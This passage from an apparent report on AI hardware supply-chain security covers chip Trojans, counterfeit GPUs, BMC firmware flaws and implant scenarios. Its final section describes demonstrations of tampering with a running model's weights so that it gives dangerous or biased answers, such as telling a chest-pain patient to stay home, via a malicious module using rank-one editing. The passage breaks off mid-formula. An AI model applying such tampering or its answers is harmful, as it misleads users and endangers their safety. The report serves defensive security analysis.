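| False alarms for added cells | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms for replaced cells | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| Imaging time | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |

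The team found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms, or about one per 6,600 cells. Someone has to examine each one. On the 28 nm chip, only 7 of the 367 flagged cells were real changes. Dust was part of the problem, because a single speck or hair on that chip can hide a whole row of cells, according to Ruhr University Bochum. The researchers expect better results with a clean room and a microscope built for chips.

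Each change in the test was a single cell, which made it harder to detect than most real Trojans. Those need many cells, and finding one would be enough to raise suspicion. But the red team picked its changes at random, which made the test easier, because an attacker would look for cells that resemble each other.

Large processors also take far longer to image. The 36 hours of imaging at 28 nm covered just under one square millimetre. At that speed, one microscope would need more than three years to image a processor of 800 square millimetres, about the largest that factories print in one piece.

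### Swaps that the images cannot show

In March 2026, Dorschel and colleagues went back to the images behind the 2023 results to find out whether the three misses came from poor images or from cells that really do look alike. For each type of cell, they combined up to 50 examples and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them, which removes most of the noise. They then compared every pair of cell types that have the same width but different functions. The similarity score is the share of vias that coincide. If 12 of the 16 vias in two cells match, the score is 0.75, and identical patterns score 1.

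The average score was between 0.35 and 0.37 at 90, 65 and 40 nm, and 0.5 at 28 nm. One pair had identical patterns at 90 nm, as did one at 40 nm and five at 28 nm, while the closest pairs at 65 nm scored 0.97. Many of the closest pairs are logical opposites, such as a buffer, which passes a signal on, and an inverter, which flips it. Cleaner images of the same kind would not distinguish the two members of an identical pair, because their vias are in the same places.

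The new method also did better on the original test, finding all six replaced cells on every chip. False alarms fell from 136 to 30 at 90 nm and from 343 to 91 at 28 nm, but rose from 11 to 16 at 40 nm. At 65 nm they rose from 6 to more than 5,000 because the program misclassified bright specks as vias. Dorschel and colleagues recommend using the old and new methods together.

An inspection that finds every random swap could still miss one that an attacker chose because it is invisible. To show the danger, the researchers altered the layout of Ibex, an open-source processor, so that its check on whether a program may use protected functions always passes. This took two swaps at 28 nm and three at 65 nm, with no change to the wiring. They did not manufacture the altered processors. Because the Trojan has no trigger, it would be discovered as soon as a program tried a forbidden operation and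 succeeded. A stealthier version would need many more swaps.

The cells are indistinguishable in the study's images, which were taken from the back of the chip, but a more expensive technique that makes doping visible might tell some of them apart. Dorschel and colleagues also ran no electrical tests, which might catch some swaps. They expect the problem to grow as features shrink further, but their evidence comes from one 28 nm cell library, and today's AI processors use much smaller features. The 65 nm Trojan is also less certain to escape detection than the 28 nm one. The new method caught roughly half or more of the swaps even in the closest 65 nm pairs, though an inspector would have to pick them out from thousands of false alarms.

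### How many chips to destroy

Imaging destroys the chip, so a buyer can inspect only a sample. Suppose a foundry has altered a share *p* of a large batch and the buyer destroys *n* chips chosen at random. Each has a probability of 1 − *p* of being clean, so the chance of missing every altered chip is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of the chips are altered and the buyer inspects 100 at random, the chance that none of the inspected chips is altered is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. To bring that chance below 5 per cent, the buyer needs to inspect at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) chips, where *p* is the fraction altered. That is 299 chips if 1 per cent are altered and 2,995 if only one in a thousand is.

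The formula assumes that the batch is much larger than the sample. In a batch of 1,000 with ten altered chips, inspecting 258 is enough, though that is more than a quarter of the batch. The formula also assumes perfect inspection. If inspectors recognise an altered chip only half the time, *p*/2 replaces *p* and the buyer needs 598 chips. If the images cannot show the change, inspecting more chips does not help. Even for the small 28 nm chip in the 2023 study, imaging 299 samples would take one microscope about 15 months.

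This advantage costs the attacker money, because altering only some of the chips usually takes a second mask. Ashok and colleagues think a foundry might accept the cost for a valuable target, such as a bank's login cards, where a few altered cards could be worth a lot of money. An attacker who uses a single set of masks alters every chip, so inspecting one well-chosen sample can be enough to find the change if it is visible.

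### Inspecting wafers in the factory

Checking every chip during manufacture would remove the sampling problem. NIST's *Chip Traceability Viewpoint* (2026) summarises a January 2026 talk in which Effendi Leobandung of IBM proposed detecting tampering from inline data, the measurements a factory takes as wafers move along the production line. The method leaves the chips intact, but NIST's summary contains no test results.

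*Inspection and Identification to Enable Secure Chip Processing* (Leobandung and Haensch, 2020), a patent application from IBM, describes a related idea in more detail, though it may not be the same method. An electron microscope would scan every chip after each major patterning step, before the next layer covers it. A third party would control the microscope and compare the scans with its own copy of the design, and the factory would discard any altered wafer. Deliberately damaged memory bits would also give each chip a hidden identity.

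The foundry would have to let an outsider's machine onto its production line, and a foundry that intended to cheat would have good reason to refuse. The scans would also have to be far faster than those of Puschner and colleagues, which took about a day or more per chip for a single layer.

### Language models as design reviewers

Design code is text, so a language model can read it and point out suspicious parts. Faruque and colleagues tried this with three general-purpose models on designs for a memory, an encryption circuit and a serial port. After they altered the code, Gemini 1.5 Pro still scored 100 per cent on both detection measures. GPT-4o fell to 85.7 per cent on one of them, and Llama 3.1 scored 66.7 and 85.7 per cent. All three became worse at identifying which lines belonged to the Trojan. The test was probably small, since 85.7 per cent is six out of seven. The models date from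 2024, and current ones may well do better.

*VeriChat* (Saha, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) connects a language model to a library of research papers and to open-source programs for simulation and formal checking. In the demonstration, a user uploads part of an encryption circuit containing a planted Trojan, which leaks the key through a status light once three particular bytes activate it. The system found seven extra storage elements, wrote a test that triggered the Trojan and, on the third attempt, produced a formal proof that the key could leak.

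Automating all these steps is useful, but the Trojan was easy to spot because its storage elements had names such as "trojan_armed" and "leak_bit_cnt", which no attacker would choose. The demonstration used a single design, so it provides neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate for clean designs. Saha and colleagues also report a score of 87.73 per cent, but this is the share of correct statements in the system's answers to 40 questions about hardware security, not the share of Trojans it finds.

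The third example, from *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), uses a real AI accelerator. An automated system examined the module of NVIDIA's open-source Deep Learning Accelerator that receives configuration requests. The system identified a possible flaw, that the module does not check who sent a request, and generated tests for it. In simulation, the module passed on 30 of 31 requests without any such check, and the other went to an unused address. This is a missing safeguard rather than a Trojan, and Hasan and colleagues say that it may be harmless if other parts of the chip do the checking. The result suggests that such tools can handle at least one module of a realistic accelerator, but it does not show that they can find a deliberately hidden circuit.

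None of these tests shows whether a detector will work on a design unlike those it was trained on. *TrojanLoC* (2025) trains its detector on more than 17,000 designs, but they cover only four families of Trojan. *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families* (2026) tests two conventional machine-learning detectors using 16 circuits from Trust-Hub, a public collection of Trojans. Both detectors did worse when their training data contained no circuit from the same family as the one under test. High scores on mixed collections may therefore come partly from recognising familiar circuits. Language models might do better, but their training data may have included Trust-Hub's public files, so a convincing test would need new, unpublished designs. Knechtel and colleagues add that other researchers have questioned Trust-Hub's validity.

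### Commercial tools and services

There is very little independent evidence on commercial products. An article in Microwave Journal presents Universal Chip Telemetry, a chip-monitoring technology, as a defence against counterfeit and Trojan parts. The German research organisation Fraunhofer described its work on physical analysis of chips in a 2023 talk, *Advanced Physical Analysis of Integrated Circuits for Tampering Detection*. Neither appears to have had a published blind test for Trojans like the one in Bochum. Puschner and colleagues have released their images, design files and code, so a buyer could ask an imaging service to find the 40 changes before paying for its work. This would be only a minimum check, since the answers are now public.

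### Remedies and their cost

The cheapest measures come before manufacture. Dorschel and colleagues would start by guarding the layout file and logging every change to it. Designers can then stop using cell types that look identical to another type. In a trial at 28 nm, the researchers banned the nine cell types in the five identical-looking pairs. This increased the chip's area by 0.013 per cent and its power use by 0.022 per cent, and worsened its timing by 0.047 per cent. An attacker could still insert a banned cell, but it would no longer look like the one it replaced.

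Designers can also fill the empty space that a Trojan would need. Filler cells with no function are a weak defence because an attacker can remove them without affecting the chip. Packing the working cells more tightly is better, but the 2019 framework's analysis of more than 60 layouts found that existing defences of this kind still left tens to thousands of ways to insert a Trojan.

Knechtel and colleagues ran a harder test of tighter packing on six encryption circuits in a 7 nm technology. Four teams with 23 designers in total rearranged the layouts, filling up to 88 to 95 per cent of the available sites, while three attackers tried to insert 36 Trojans. The defenders spent an estimated 3,240 hours and the attackers 1,080. With their most aggressive method, the attackers inserted every Trojan into every protected layout. Most of these insertions broke timing limits or manufacturing rules,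 so an attacker would have had more work to do before production, but a few met the limits, the rules or both. Tight packing therefore makes the attack more laborious but does not rule it out. Many of the protected layouts were smaller than the originals, so tight packing need not make a chip worse.

Logic locking is meant to stop the foundry from understanding the circuit. The designer adds gates that work correctly only with a secret key, and a trusted party loads the key after manufacture. This requires extra gates, protected memory for the key and another step before the chip can be sold. Attackers have learned to guess keys from the circuit's structure, often with machine learning. Wang and colleagues combine locking with tighter layouts and report that their scheme resisted four such attacks with reasonable overhead, but they evaluated it themselves. Locking does not protect against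 a dishonest insider who knows the key.

In split manufacturing, one foundry makes the transistors and the lowest wires, and another adds the remaining wires, so the first foundry cannot see how the whole circuit connects. The buyer has to find two foundries with compatible processes, pay for the extra handling and accept that some wafers will fail during production.

Redundancy is a safeguard for cases where inspection may miss a Trojan. A buyer can run the same calculation on chips from two unrelated suppliers and stop if the answers differ, or use three and take the majority answer, at two or three times the hardware cost. NYU Tandon's *Cybersecurity Researchers Design a Chip that Checks for Sabotage* (2016) describes a possible alternative, in which the chip produces a proof that each calculation is correct and a separate module checks it. Both approaches catch wrong answers, but they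 would not detect a Trojan that leaks a key while calculating correctly.

If inspectors find a Trojan in a delivered batch, the buyer usually has to reject the whole batch. Ashok and colleagues warn that even where a firmware patch is possible, the attacker may already have used the Trojan to open another way in. A new production run typically takes about three months and will reproduce the Trojan unless the buyer first finds out whether the change was made in the design, the layout file or the masks.

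## Counterfeit parts and altered circuit boards

A chip can be dangerous even if nobody has altered its design. A seller may have pulled it from a scrapped server and sold it as new, or a factory worker may have soldered an extra part beside it. Recycled chips and added parts are usually easier to find than a Trojan inside the silicon, because inspectors can often see them without destroying anything.

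### Kinds of counterfeit

Most counterfeiters have no reason to add a malicious function, but some kinds of counterfeit could carry one more easily than others.

| Type | What the buyer gets | Danger to reliability | Could it carry a malicious change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recycled | A used chip sold as new | Wear, or heat damage from its removal | Seldom, but a used memory chip may still hold someone else's code |
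| Relabelled | A genuine chip marked as a better or newer one | Errors under loads it was not built for | Seldom, since the seller changes only the marking |
| Overproduced | Surplus that a factory made without the designer's permission | The factory may have skipped the final tests | Only if the factory also altered the circuit |
| Cloned | An unauthorised copy of someone else's design | Unknown quality | Yes, because the copier controls the whole circuit |
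| Falsely documented | A part with forged test results or proof of origin | Depends on the part | Yes, because false papers can hide any history |

The trade in counterfeits also helps saboteurs indirectly, because a company that accepts chips from an unknown broker based on forged papers would accept tampered chips the same way.

### Fake and rebuilt graphics cards

The public cases in AI hardware mostly concern NVIDIA's RTX 4090 and 5090, gaming cards that people also use to run AI models. In June 2025, a buyer paid 10,000 yuan (about $1,394) each for four RTX 4090s, and three were fakes, according to ITC.ua's *The next level of scam*. The article recommends checking the QR code on the processor, which sits slightly lower on a real RTX 4090 than on the older chips that forgers use. But this forger had put the code in the right place, according to a social media post quoted in the article,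 and the colour of the chip's base revealed the fake.

*Almost perfect forgery*, from heise online, describes a card with falsely labelled memory chips and an older processor relabelled AD102-300-A1, the correct name for an RTX 4090 chip. The card produced no picture, and the false labels became clear only under a microscope. Other forgeries use a fake processor instead of a real chip. In June 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Scammers in China sell $222 RTX 4090 with fake GPU die* described a broken card whose processor was a piece of plastic. Tom's Hardware's *Buyer pays $350 for broken RTX 4090 project* reports that a buyer in another case paid $350 for a dummy board with a realistic fake processor and swapped memory.

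Some sellers remove the valuable parts. Khan's *User Gets Scammed By Buying A “Cheap” RTX 5090 For $2,000* describes a card that arrived without its processor or memory. According to 3DTested's *eBay seller gets scammed as customer returns $4,000 RTX 5090*, people in China reportedly move such chips onto compact cards for AI servers. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) found independent repair shops there that salvage chips from dead boards and modify them by hand.

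These are individual stories, several of them about suspiciously cheap or broken cards, so they don't show how common counterfeits are. None concerns a data-centre processor bought from an authorised supplier, and none of the fakes had a malicious function. For an AI company, a rebuilt card that works may be a bigger worry than a plastic one that fails at once, because the rebuilt card may go into a server even though nobody knows who has handled it.

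### What an extra part on a board could do

The most useful place for an attacker to put a malicious part on a server board is next to the baseboard management controller (BMC), the small separate computer that lets administrators control the server remotely. The BMC loads its software from a flash memory chip over a few wires. A part attached to those wires could change some of the data on its way to the BMC.

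Theodore Markettos, a hardware security researcher at Cambridge, works through such an attack in Light Blue Touchpaper's *Making sense of the Supermicro motherboard attack*. The connection uses four signal wires, so a six-pin part could tap all four and draw power through its other two pins. If the BMC's start-up code allows it, the part could change a few start-up settings to make the BMC fetch its operating system over the network from the attacker's machine, so the part would not need to contain a complete malicious program. The BMC can potentially read and write much of the server's main memory, so the attacker could then copy or alter its contents.

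The attacker would need access to the factory. According to Markettos, they would have to change both the board's layout and the instructions for the robots that place the components. Adding the part afterwards would probably leave visible wires. Swapping the flash chip for an altered one of the same shape is easier, since a person with a soldering station could do it at a repair shop or while the server is in transit.

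Readers of the article raised several objections. One asked why an attacker would not just load malicious firmware at the factory. Markettos replied that buyers regularly update firmware, which would erase the malicious version but leave an implant in place. A hardware engineer argued that the implant and the flash chip would send conflicting signals on the same wire, and Markettos answered that the implant could use a stronger current. The best objection came from an administrator of computing clusters, who pointed out that a well-run data centre puts its BMCs on an isolated network with no route to the internet. Markettos agreed that this setup did not fit the scenario well, though a BMC might still send data through the server's main network port if the attacker wrote more elaborate code.

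### The Supermicro dispute

On 4 October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese intelligence agents had put malicious chips into servers made by the American company Supermicro. According to DCD's *Years later Bloomberg doubles down disputed Supermicro supply chain hack story*, Bloomberg alleged that Amazon had found chips the size of a grain of rice while considering buying Elemental Technologies and had told the FBI. It also alleged that Apple had found a chip and removed all its Supermicro servers. Five days later, Bloomberg published security consultant Yossi Appleboum's claim that he had found an implant on a Supermicro server at a large American telecommunications company after noticing unusual communications, according to CDRinfo's *Super Micro Servers Manipulated* (2018).

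Apple and Amazon denied the story, Apple in a letter to Congress. ServeTheHome's *Bloomberg Sources Raise Questions* lists the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA), the US Department of Homeland Security, the Director of National Intelligence and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre as having no evidence for it. Bloomberg cited anonymous sources, including six current and former senior national security officials. Supermicro hired the investigations firm Nardello & Co, which found no evidence of malicious chips. That finding carries limited weight because Supermicro chose the firm, but the agencies and customers had less reason to protect the company.

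Bloomberg returned to the subject in February 2021. Vumetric's *Supermicro spy chips, the sequel* (2021) summarises its three main incidents. In 2010, the US Defense Department allegedly found thousands of computers sending data to China because of code hidden in the chips that handle start-up. In 2014, Intel allegedly found that hackers had entered its network through a server that fetched malware from a supplier's update site. The third was an FBI warning to companies in 2015. Supermicro (2021) called the report a mishmash of inaccurate allegations. It acknowledged that an Intel employee had once raised a question, which it could not verify, and said it had since replaced the update site with a more secure one. The incidents of 2010 and 2014 involve malicious code, so even if Bloomberg described them correctly, they do not confirm that anyone added a chip to a board.

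Researchers have shown that an implant of this kind could work. In a December 2018 conference talk, *Modchips of the State*, Trammell Hudson cautioned that nobody outside Bloomberg knew whether its sources were right. The talk's abstract, held by the German technical library TIB, describes a working prototype that attaches to the flash chip's wires and has abilities similar to those in the Bloomberg article. Hackaday's *Building A Proof Of Concept Hardware Implant* reports that Nicolas Oberli of Kudelski Security built another model to explore how an implant could communicate with its host.

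No one has publicly produced an altered Supermicro board. In Schneier on Security's *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story* (2018), the security expert Bruce Schneier calls the attack plausible but doubts that it happened, because a photograph of the chip would have appeared by then and there are easier ways to install a backdoor. The argument about the photograph has grown stronger since, because many old servers are resold and an added part sits on the surface of the board, whereas a Trojan inside a chip can stay hidden for years. If attackers had altered thousands of boards, someone would very probably have found one, so a large-scale attack is unlikely. A handful of boards sent to chosen targets could have escaped notice, but the report remains unproven.

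### Inspecting parts and boards

AS6171, a standard from the engineering body SAE International, sets out test methods for suspected counterfeit parts. A laboratory chooses tests according to the risk, so a chip for an aircraft gets more tests than a chip for a toy.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Visual inspection, with a microscope and solvents | Sanded or repainted surfaces and wrong markings | A very good relabelling job, and anything inside |
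| X-ray imaging | A missing chip, or one of the wrong size or with different wiring | Changes within the circuit |
| X-ray fluorescence | The wrong metals in the contacts | Genuine parts with a false history |
| Acoustic microscopy | Cracks and gaps from heat or rough handling | Parts that someone removed carefully |
| Opening the package | The maker's marks on the silicon | Any part the laboratory did not open, since this test is destructive |
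| Electrical tests | Wrong speed or memory size, or signs of wear | Functions that the tests never use |

An X-ray would have exposed the plastic processor at once. For speed tests, SlashGear's *Worried Your Used NVIDIA RTX GPU Is Counterfeit?* says a real RTX 4090 should be 30 to 60 per cent faster than a 3090 Ti in demanding games. It also recommends GPU-Z, a free program that labels many counterfeit cards as fake, though an outdated copy may label genuine ones as fake too. Neither check works on a card sold as broken.

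Inspectors check a complete board by comparing photographs and X-rays of it with a golden reference or with the design files. A chip in a position that the design leaves empty is easy to spot, and an X-ray can show silicon inside a part that is supposed to be a simple capacitor. But manufacturers often substitute equivalent components when one runs short, so many differences are harmless and someone has to investigate each one. If the factory altered every board, a reference board from the same factory would have the same implant, and only a comparison with the original design files could reveal it.

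Electrical measurements can find small changes that are hard to see. *ChipletQuake* (2025) explains that a board's power and ground layers form a cavity in which electrical waves resonate, much as sound does in a pipe. Near a resonant frequency, even a small added part noticeably changes the impedance, the board's resistance to alternating current. The resonant frequencies are

f = (1 / 2π√(με)) × √((mπ/a)² + (nπ/b)² + (pπ/d)²)

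where a, b and d are the dimensions of the cavity, m, n and p are whole numbers that identify the resonance, and μ and ε describe the magnetic and electrical properties of the material between the layers. For a bare board 30 centimetres long, made of a typical fibreglass material, the lowest frequency is about 250 MHz. Components on a real board shift these values, so the tester still needs measurements from a clean board.

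Researchers have studied altered boards less than altered chips, according to *SenTrojan*. The sensor Trojans it describes would be hard to find by eye because they exploit the normal behaviour of analogue parts, such as the way an amplifier distorts a signal that is too strong.

Surface fingerprints only check whether a part is the same one that left the factory. The maker photographs the tiny random irregularities on each part, and the buyer later takes another picture and compares the two. This would catch a swapped chip even if the new one had a perfect label. It cannot show what is inside the part, and it does not work for parts that nobody photographed originally. A secret cryptographic key inside the chip can serve the same purpose electronically.

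Several companies sell tools for detecting counterfeit parts. Alitheon's FeaturePrint fingerprints the surfaces of parts, Battelle's Barricade identifies counterfeits from their electrical behaviour, and Cybord analyses the photographs that assembly lines already take of components. These descriptions come from the vendors, and independent measurements of how many counterfeits the tools miss are hard to find. A buyer could test a tool by mixing known counterfeits into a batch of genuine parts without telling the vendor which is which.

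### Recording who held the part

Traceability means recording who made a part, who held it at each step and where it ended up. In the talk summarised by SEMI, Qualcomm's O'Loughlin also said that no single company can see the whole chain. *Semiconductor Supply Chain & Traceability Effort at NIST* (Lightman, Amberiadis and Rekhi, 2026) reports that industry participants at a NIST workshop in April 2025 chose traceability as their main goal for both the short and long term.

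*Supply Chain Traceability*, a NIST draft (Pease, Wallace and colleagues, 2025), proposes five kinds of record, for making, assembling, shipping, receiving and using a part. Each record is cryptographically linked to earlier ones, so a buyer can trace a finished machine back to the chip factory, and later changes to old records can be detected. The final version, *Supply Chain Traceability Principles* (Pease, Wallace and colleagues, 2026), is a framework rather than a running service. It needs no central database and lets companies disclose only what a buyer needs. According to NIST's *Finalized Manufacturing Supply Chain Traceability Meta-Framework*, example software was still under final review.

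Large buyers described their needs at a second workshop in January 2026. According to NIST's summary, Eric Eilertson of Microsoft and Jeff Andersen of Google said in a joint talk that cloud companies must verify that their hardware is authentic but cannot do it alone. Apoorav Trehan, also of Microsoft, spoke about how hard it is to see into the supply chain. Joshua Schiffman of HP said traceability helps with quality, digital security, physical security, regulation and sourcing. The summary includes no figures on how many counterfeit or altered parts Microsoft or Google has caught.

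Lightman and colleagues report that companies are willing to agree on shared standards but reluctant to replace their internal systems or reveal confidential data. They also disagree about who should pay. The cloud and chip companies gave themselves six months to agree on a minimum set of data, and NIST planned to start on a prototype in 2026 and probably hold a workshop about it in spring 2027. Demand is another obstacle. Jeremy Muldavin of an SAE committee told Rekhi and colleagues' 2024 workshop that the market showed very little preference for assured parts, though their report gives no sales figures. Intel already sells some traceability through its Transparent Supply Chain programme, which gives customers data on the origin and integrity of components, but the workshop report includes no independent test of it.

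Even a perfect custody record can miss a swapped chip. Suppose a chip maker ships flash chips to a board factory. The factory signs for them, records that chip 4,117 went onto board 88, and signs again when it ships the board. In between, a technician replaces chip 4,117 with an altered one that carries the same marking. Every signature is valid and the record has no gap, because the factory was entitled to hold the board the whole time. Checking for the original chip's surface fingerprint or internal key would expose the swap, but would not reveal an extra part soldered next to a genuine chip. If the buyer did discover tampering, the record would still help narrow the search to the few organisations that held the board.

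Recent smuggling cases show that authorised holders can abuse their position. *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further* (Chen, 2026) reports allegations that Supermicro executives and employees diverted restricted AI servers to China. The company has dismissed several employees over the $2.5 billion affair and says that senior management did not know, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro fires several employees following investigation*. These cases are unrelated to the spy-chip story, and nobody has alleged that the servers were altered. Thieves have also faked GPS signals while stealing data-centre equipment in transit, according to Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit*, so an unbroken location log does not prove that a shipment stayed on its route.

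### After a suspicious find

The buyer should take the part out of service and lock it away with its packaging and paperwork. If the buyer returns it for a refund, the seller may resell it, and the buyer loses the evidence. Buyers can also warn others through the Government-Industry Data Exchange Program, a shared US database of problem parts, or through ERAI, a private company that collects similar reports. A report helps only if it identifies the part precisely, which can be hard because relabelled chips may carry the lot numbers of genuine ones.

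Replacing a counterfeit chip may be enough if it was merely old or slow. If the part was malicious, the owner should replace the whole board, which may have other alterations, and change any passwords and keys the server held. Markettos thinks blocking the BMC's network traffic might stop a simple implant, but he doubts many owners would want to keep such a board.

The hardest job is finding sister parts, those from the same batch that are already in other machines. If a reel of 3,000 flash chips contained altered ones and each board uses one chip, there could be 3,000 suspect servers with several owners. A factory that records only which reels it used in a given week cannot identify the boards that received the chips, so the owners must check every board from that week. The "employ" record in the NIST framework, described in NIST's *Manufacturing Supply Chain Traceability*, is meant to help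 by linking a part to the place where it was installed. But the 2025 draft left records of later maintenance to future research, so a chip fitted during a repair could be missing from the chain of records. Machines built before such records existed would need physical inspection.

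## Tampered firmware in AI servers

Many parts of an AI server run firmware, and an attacker who cannot add a new part may still be able to change the firmware in an existing one. A photograph or X-ray of the board would show nothing unusual, because every chip is genuine and in its place.

| Component | What its firmware does | What altered firmware might do |
|---|---|---|
| Main board | Starts the main processor and loads the operating system | Change the operating system as it loads |
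| Baseboard management controller (BMC) | Lets administrators control the server remotely | Restart the server from another disk or, on some models, change its memory |
| Graphics processors | Prepares the chip and its memory for use | Corrupt calculations or weaken the chip's own checks |
| Network cards | Moves data between the network and memory | Copy or redirect traffic |
| Storage drives | Finds and returns stored data | Return an altered file |

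Eclypsium, a company that sells firmware security products, adds network appliances and the security chips called TPMs to the list.

### Why a clean installation leaves it in place

Reinstalling the operating system or replacing the server's disks does not affect the BMC, which keeps its firmware, settings and user accounts in a separate flash memory chip. HD Moore of the security company runZero adds in his conference talk *Lights Out* (2026) that a firmware upgrade may not help either, because the BMC itself reports which version it is running.

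Ordinary security software can also miss altered firmware. It examines files and programs on the main processor, while the BMC has its own processor, memory and operating system. Altered main-board firmware can hide from security software by starting first. Neither kind of tampering is completely hidden. For example, an altered BMC that sends data out produces network traffic that a separate machine can record.

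### What the management controller can do

With one BMC login, an administrator can remotely control the server's keyboard, screen and power switch, replace firmware, and start the server from a disk image sent over the network. The BMC starts as soon as the server is plugged in, before the main processor does anything, and keeps running until the mains power is cut.

In 2019, researchers used an HPE controller's access to the server's main memory to recover encryption keys from a machine that the NotPetya malware had locked. Although the access was helpful here, it is dangerous because the operating system cannot detect it.

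On many servers, someone with full rights on the operating system can also control the BMC, creating accounts or loading new firmware without a BMC password. Moore also describes a shared connection inside the server that the BMC uses to identify the graphics processors, network cards and power supplies. The BMC accepts any part wired to that connection, so a counterfeit card could attack it from inside the case.

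Isolating the BMC's network, which a cluster administrator raised as a defence in the Supermicro debate, blocks only attacks that arrive over the network. It can also fail by accident, because many servers share one network port between the BMC and the main system (Kerner, 2026, *Out of band, out of mind*). If the settings reset, the BMC can pick up an address on whatever network the cable leads to, including a public one.

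### runZero's findings

In August 2026, Moore reported 123 confirmed flaws in remote-management devices and 35 draft advisories for eight makers. Moore rated nine of the flaws critical, 14 high and the other 100 medium or lower. Some let an attacker skip part of the login. In others, the sender of a message could decide whether the device checked it, or every unit of a product contained the same secret key. Most of the flaws require a valid login, but four chains of flaws, on three makers' systems, gave administrator access without one.

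runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* names Supermicro, HPE, Dell, AMI, Raritan, H3C and Fujitsu as affected, along with OpenBMC, an open-source project whose code several makers use. H3C and Dell had the most flaws, with 12 each. The total covers more than server controllers, since 20 of the 123 are in products from Lantronix and Eaton, which mainly make remote-console and power equipment. The slides for a second version of the talk, Moore, in *Lights Out*, at the DEF CON conference, also list results for NVIDIA's BlueField-3, a network card with its own processors that is common in AI servers.

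runZero then counted devices on the public internet and in a sample of its customers' internal networks.

| | Public internet | Internal networks |
|---|---|---|
| Remote-management devices | 125,430 | 130,448 |
| BMCs among them | 82,455 | 130,430 |
| Open to attack without a password through older flaws | 2,481 (2.0%) | 10,776 (8.3%) |
| The same, including the new flaws | 28,785 (22.9%) | 38,119 (29.2%) |
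| Reveal a value derived from a password | 23,288 (18.6%) | 61,817 (47.4%) |

The last row concerns a weakness in IPMI, the protocol that most BMCs use. The BMC sends a value computed from the account's password before login, so an attacker can test guesses on another computer without locking the account. Researchers have known about this since 2013, but the protocol requires the BMC to send this value, so a maker cannot fix the weakness and still follow the specification.

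These figures are approximate. About 22 per cent of the internet devices in runZero's scan were decoys that researchers had set up to attract attackers, and Moore left them in the totals. Without them, the internet rate would rise from 22.9 per cent to roughly 29 per cent, about the same as inside companies. The DEF CON slides give slightly different rates, and TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* reported 86,000 exposed BMCs from the first briefing. An outside scan supports at least the password figure. BTW Media reports that Lava's researchers found 24,650 internet addresses revealing such values in May 2026, close to runZero's 23,288.

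AI companies are among those exposed. Lava recovered the factory password for two modern Supermicro systems at an unnamed provider of graphics processors, which later fixed the problem. Kerner reports that some of the devices runZero found control a million dollars' worth of graphics hardware and have a web login with no password.

Language models did much of the searching for flaws. Moore's project processed 38 billion tokens in a month as the models examined 282 firmware versions from 40 makers. When Moore gave eight models the same HPE module, all eight found six of the twelve known issues, but two others were each found by only one model. People still had to sort out the false leads. An attacker could run the same kind of search, and most of the flaws had no patch in August. In September, runZero began publishing details of critical OpenBMC flaws in *Lights Out* (todb, 2026).

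Moore advises operators to turn off IPMI, block the channel from the operating system to the BMC, set a unique user name and password on every device and give the BMC its own network port. Operators would then manage servers through Redfish, a newer web-based protocol. That removes most of the flaws Moore found, but Redfish has its own flaws, and attackers have already exploited one.

### Have attackers used such flaws?

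A flaw shows that someone could alter a server, and a scan shows how many servers are vulnerable, but neither is evidence that anyone has altered one.

The clearest case of altered BMC firmware is iLOBleed, which the Iranian security company Amnpardaz found in HPE servers in 2021. It had been there since about 2020, survived reinstallation and could wipe the server's disks on command. When an administrator tried to upgrade the firmware, the malware faked the installation and remained in place. Four years earlier, HP had patched the flaw the attackers used, but the owners had not installed the patch, according to Ars Technica's *Supermicro server motherboards can be infected with unremovable malware*.

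In June 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned that attackers were exploiting a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC, a widely used BMC firmware package. Goodin (2025), in *Actively exploited vulnerability gives extraordinary control over server fleets*, reports that the flaw had a severity score of 10 out of 10. Staff at Eclypsium, which discovered the flaw, searched CISA's list of exploited flaws and found no earlier one in a BMC. The listing means that attackers used the flaw to gain access, but it does not show that they replaced any firmware.

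Attackers have also tampered with main-board firmware. In 2018, the security company ESET found malicious firmware called LoJax on a victim's computer. None of these cases involved an AI server that arrived with malicious firmware. The iLOBleed attackers broke into machines that were already in use, so their attack was not supply-chain tampering unless an owner later sold or rented out an infected server. The evidence for firmware tampering is still stronger than for hardware Trojans, because attackers are known to have written malicious firmware and left it in place for a year or more.

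### Changing a model's answers from below

On 29 October 2026, Eclypsium published *Trusted AI Requires Trusted Infrastructure*, a study of how an attacker could change a model by tampering with the machine that runs it. According to Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, the study lists software, firmware, memory controllers, management processors and the devices that move data in and out as the layers that control a running model. The easiest target is the host machine, with its operating system and graphics drivers.

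*AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes two demonstrations by Eclypsium on an NVIDIA platform. The researchers remotely altered a model's weights so that it gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. They also made a model advise a patient with chest pain to stay at home. Eclypsium says that such an attack takes less than a minute and that users notice nothing.

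Eclypsium also argues, without demonstrating it, that the same attacks would work on other makers' hardware, that states could aim them at chosen users, and that a small change could lead a coding model to write insecure software. All three are plausible, because weights are ordinary numbers in memory and any code that can write to that memory can change them. But the two demonstrations do not show that an attacker can change weights equally well from every layer. CNN's headline for Lyngaas (2026), *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, emphasizes hardware, although the easiest route is through software.

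A separate laboratory test shows how little an attacker needs. Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026), in *Hands Off*, used a malicious Python module to rewrite a model's weights in graphics memory with a published method called Rank-One Model Editing. The method changes one of the model's weight matrices, W, to

W′ = W + uvᵀ

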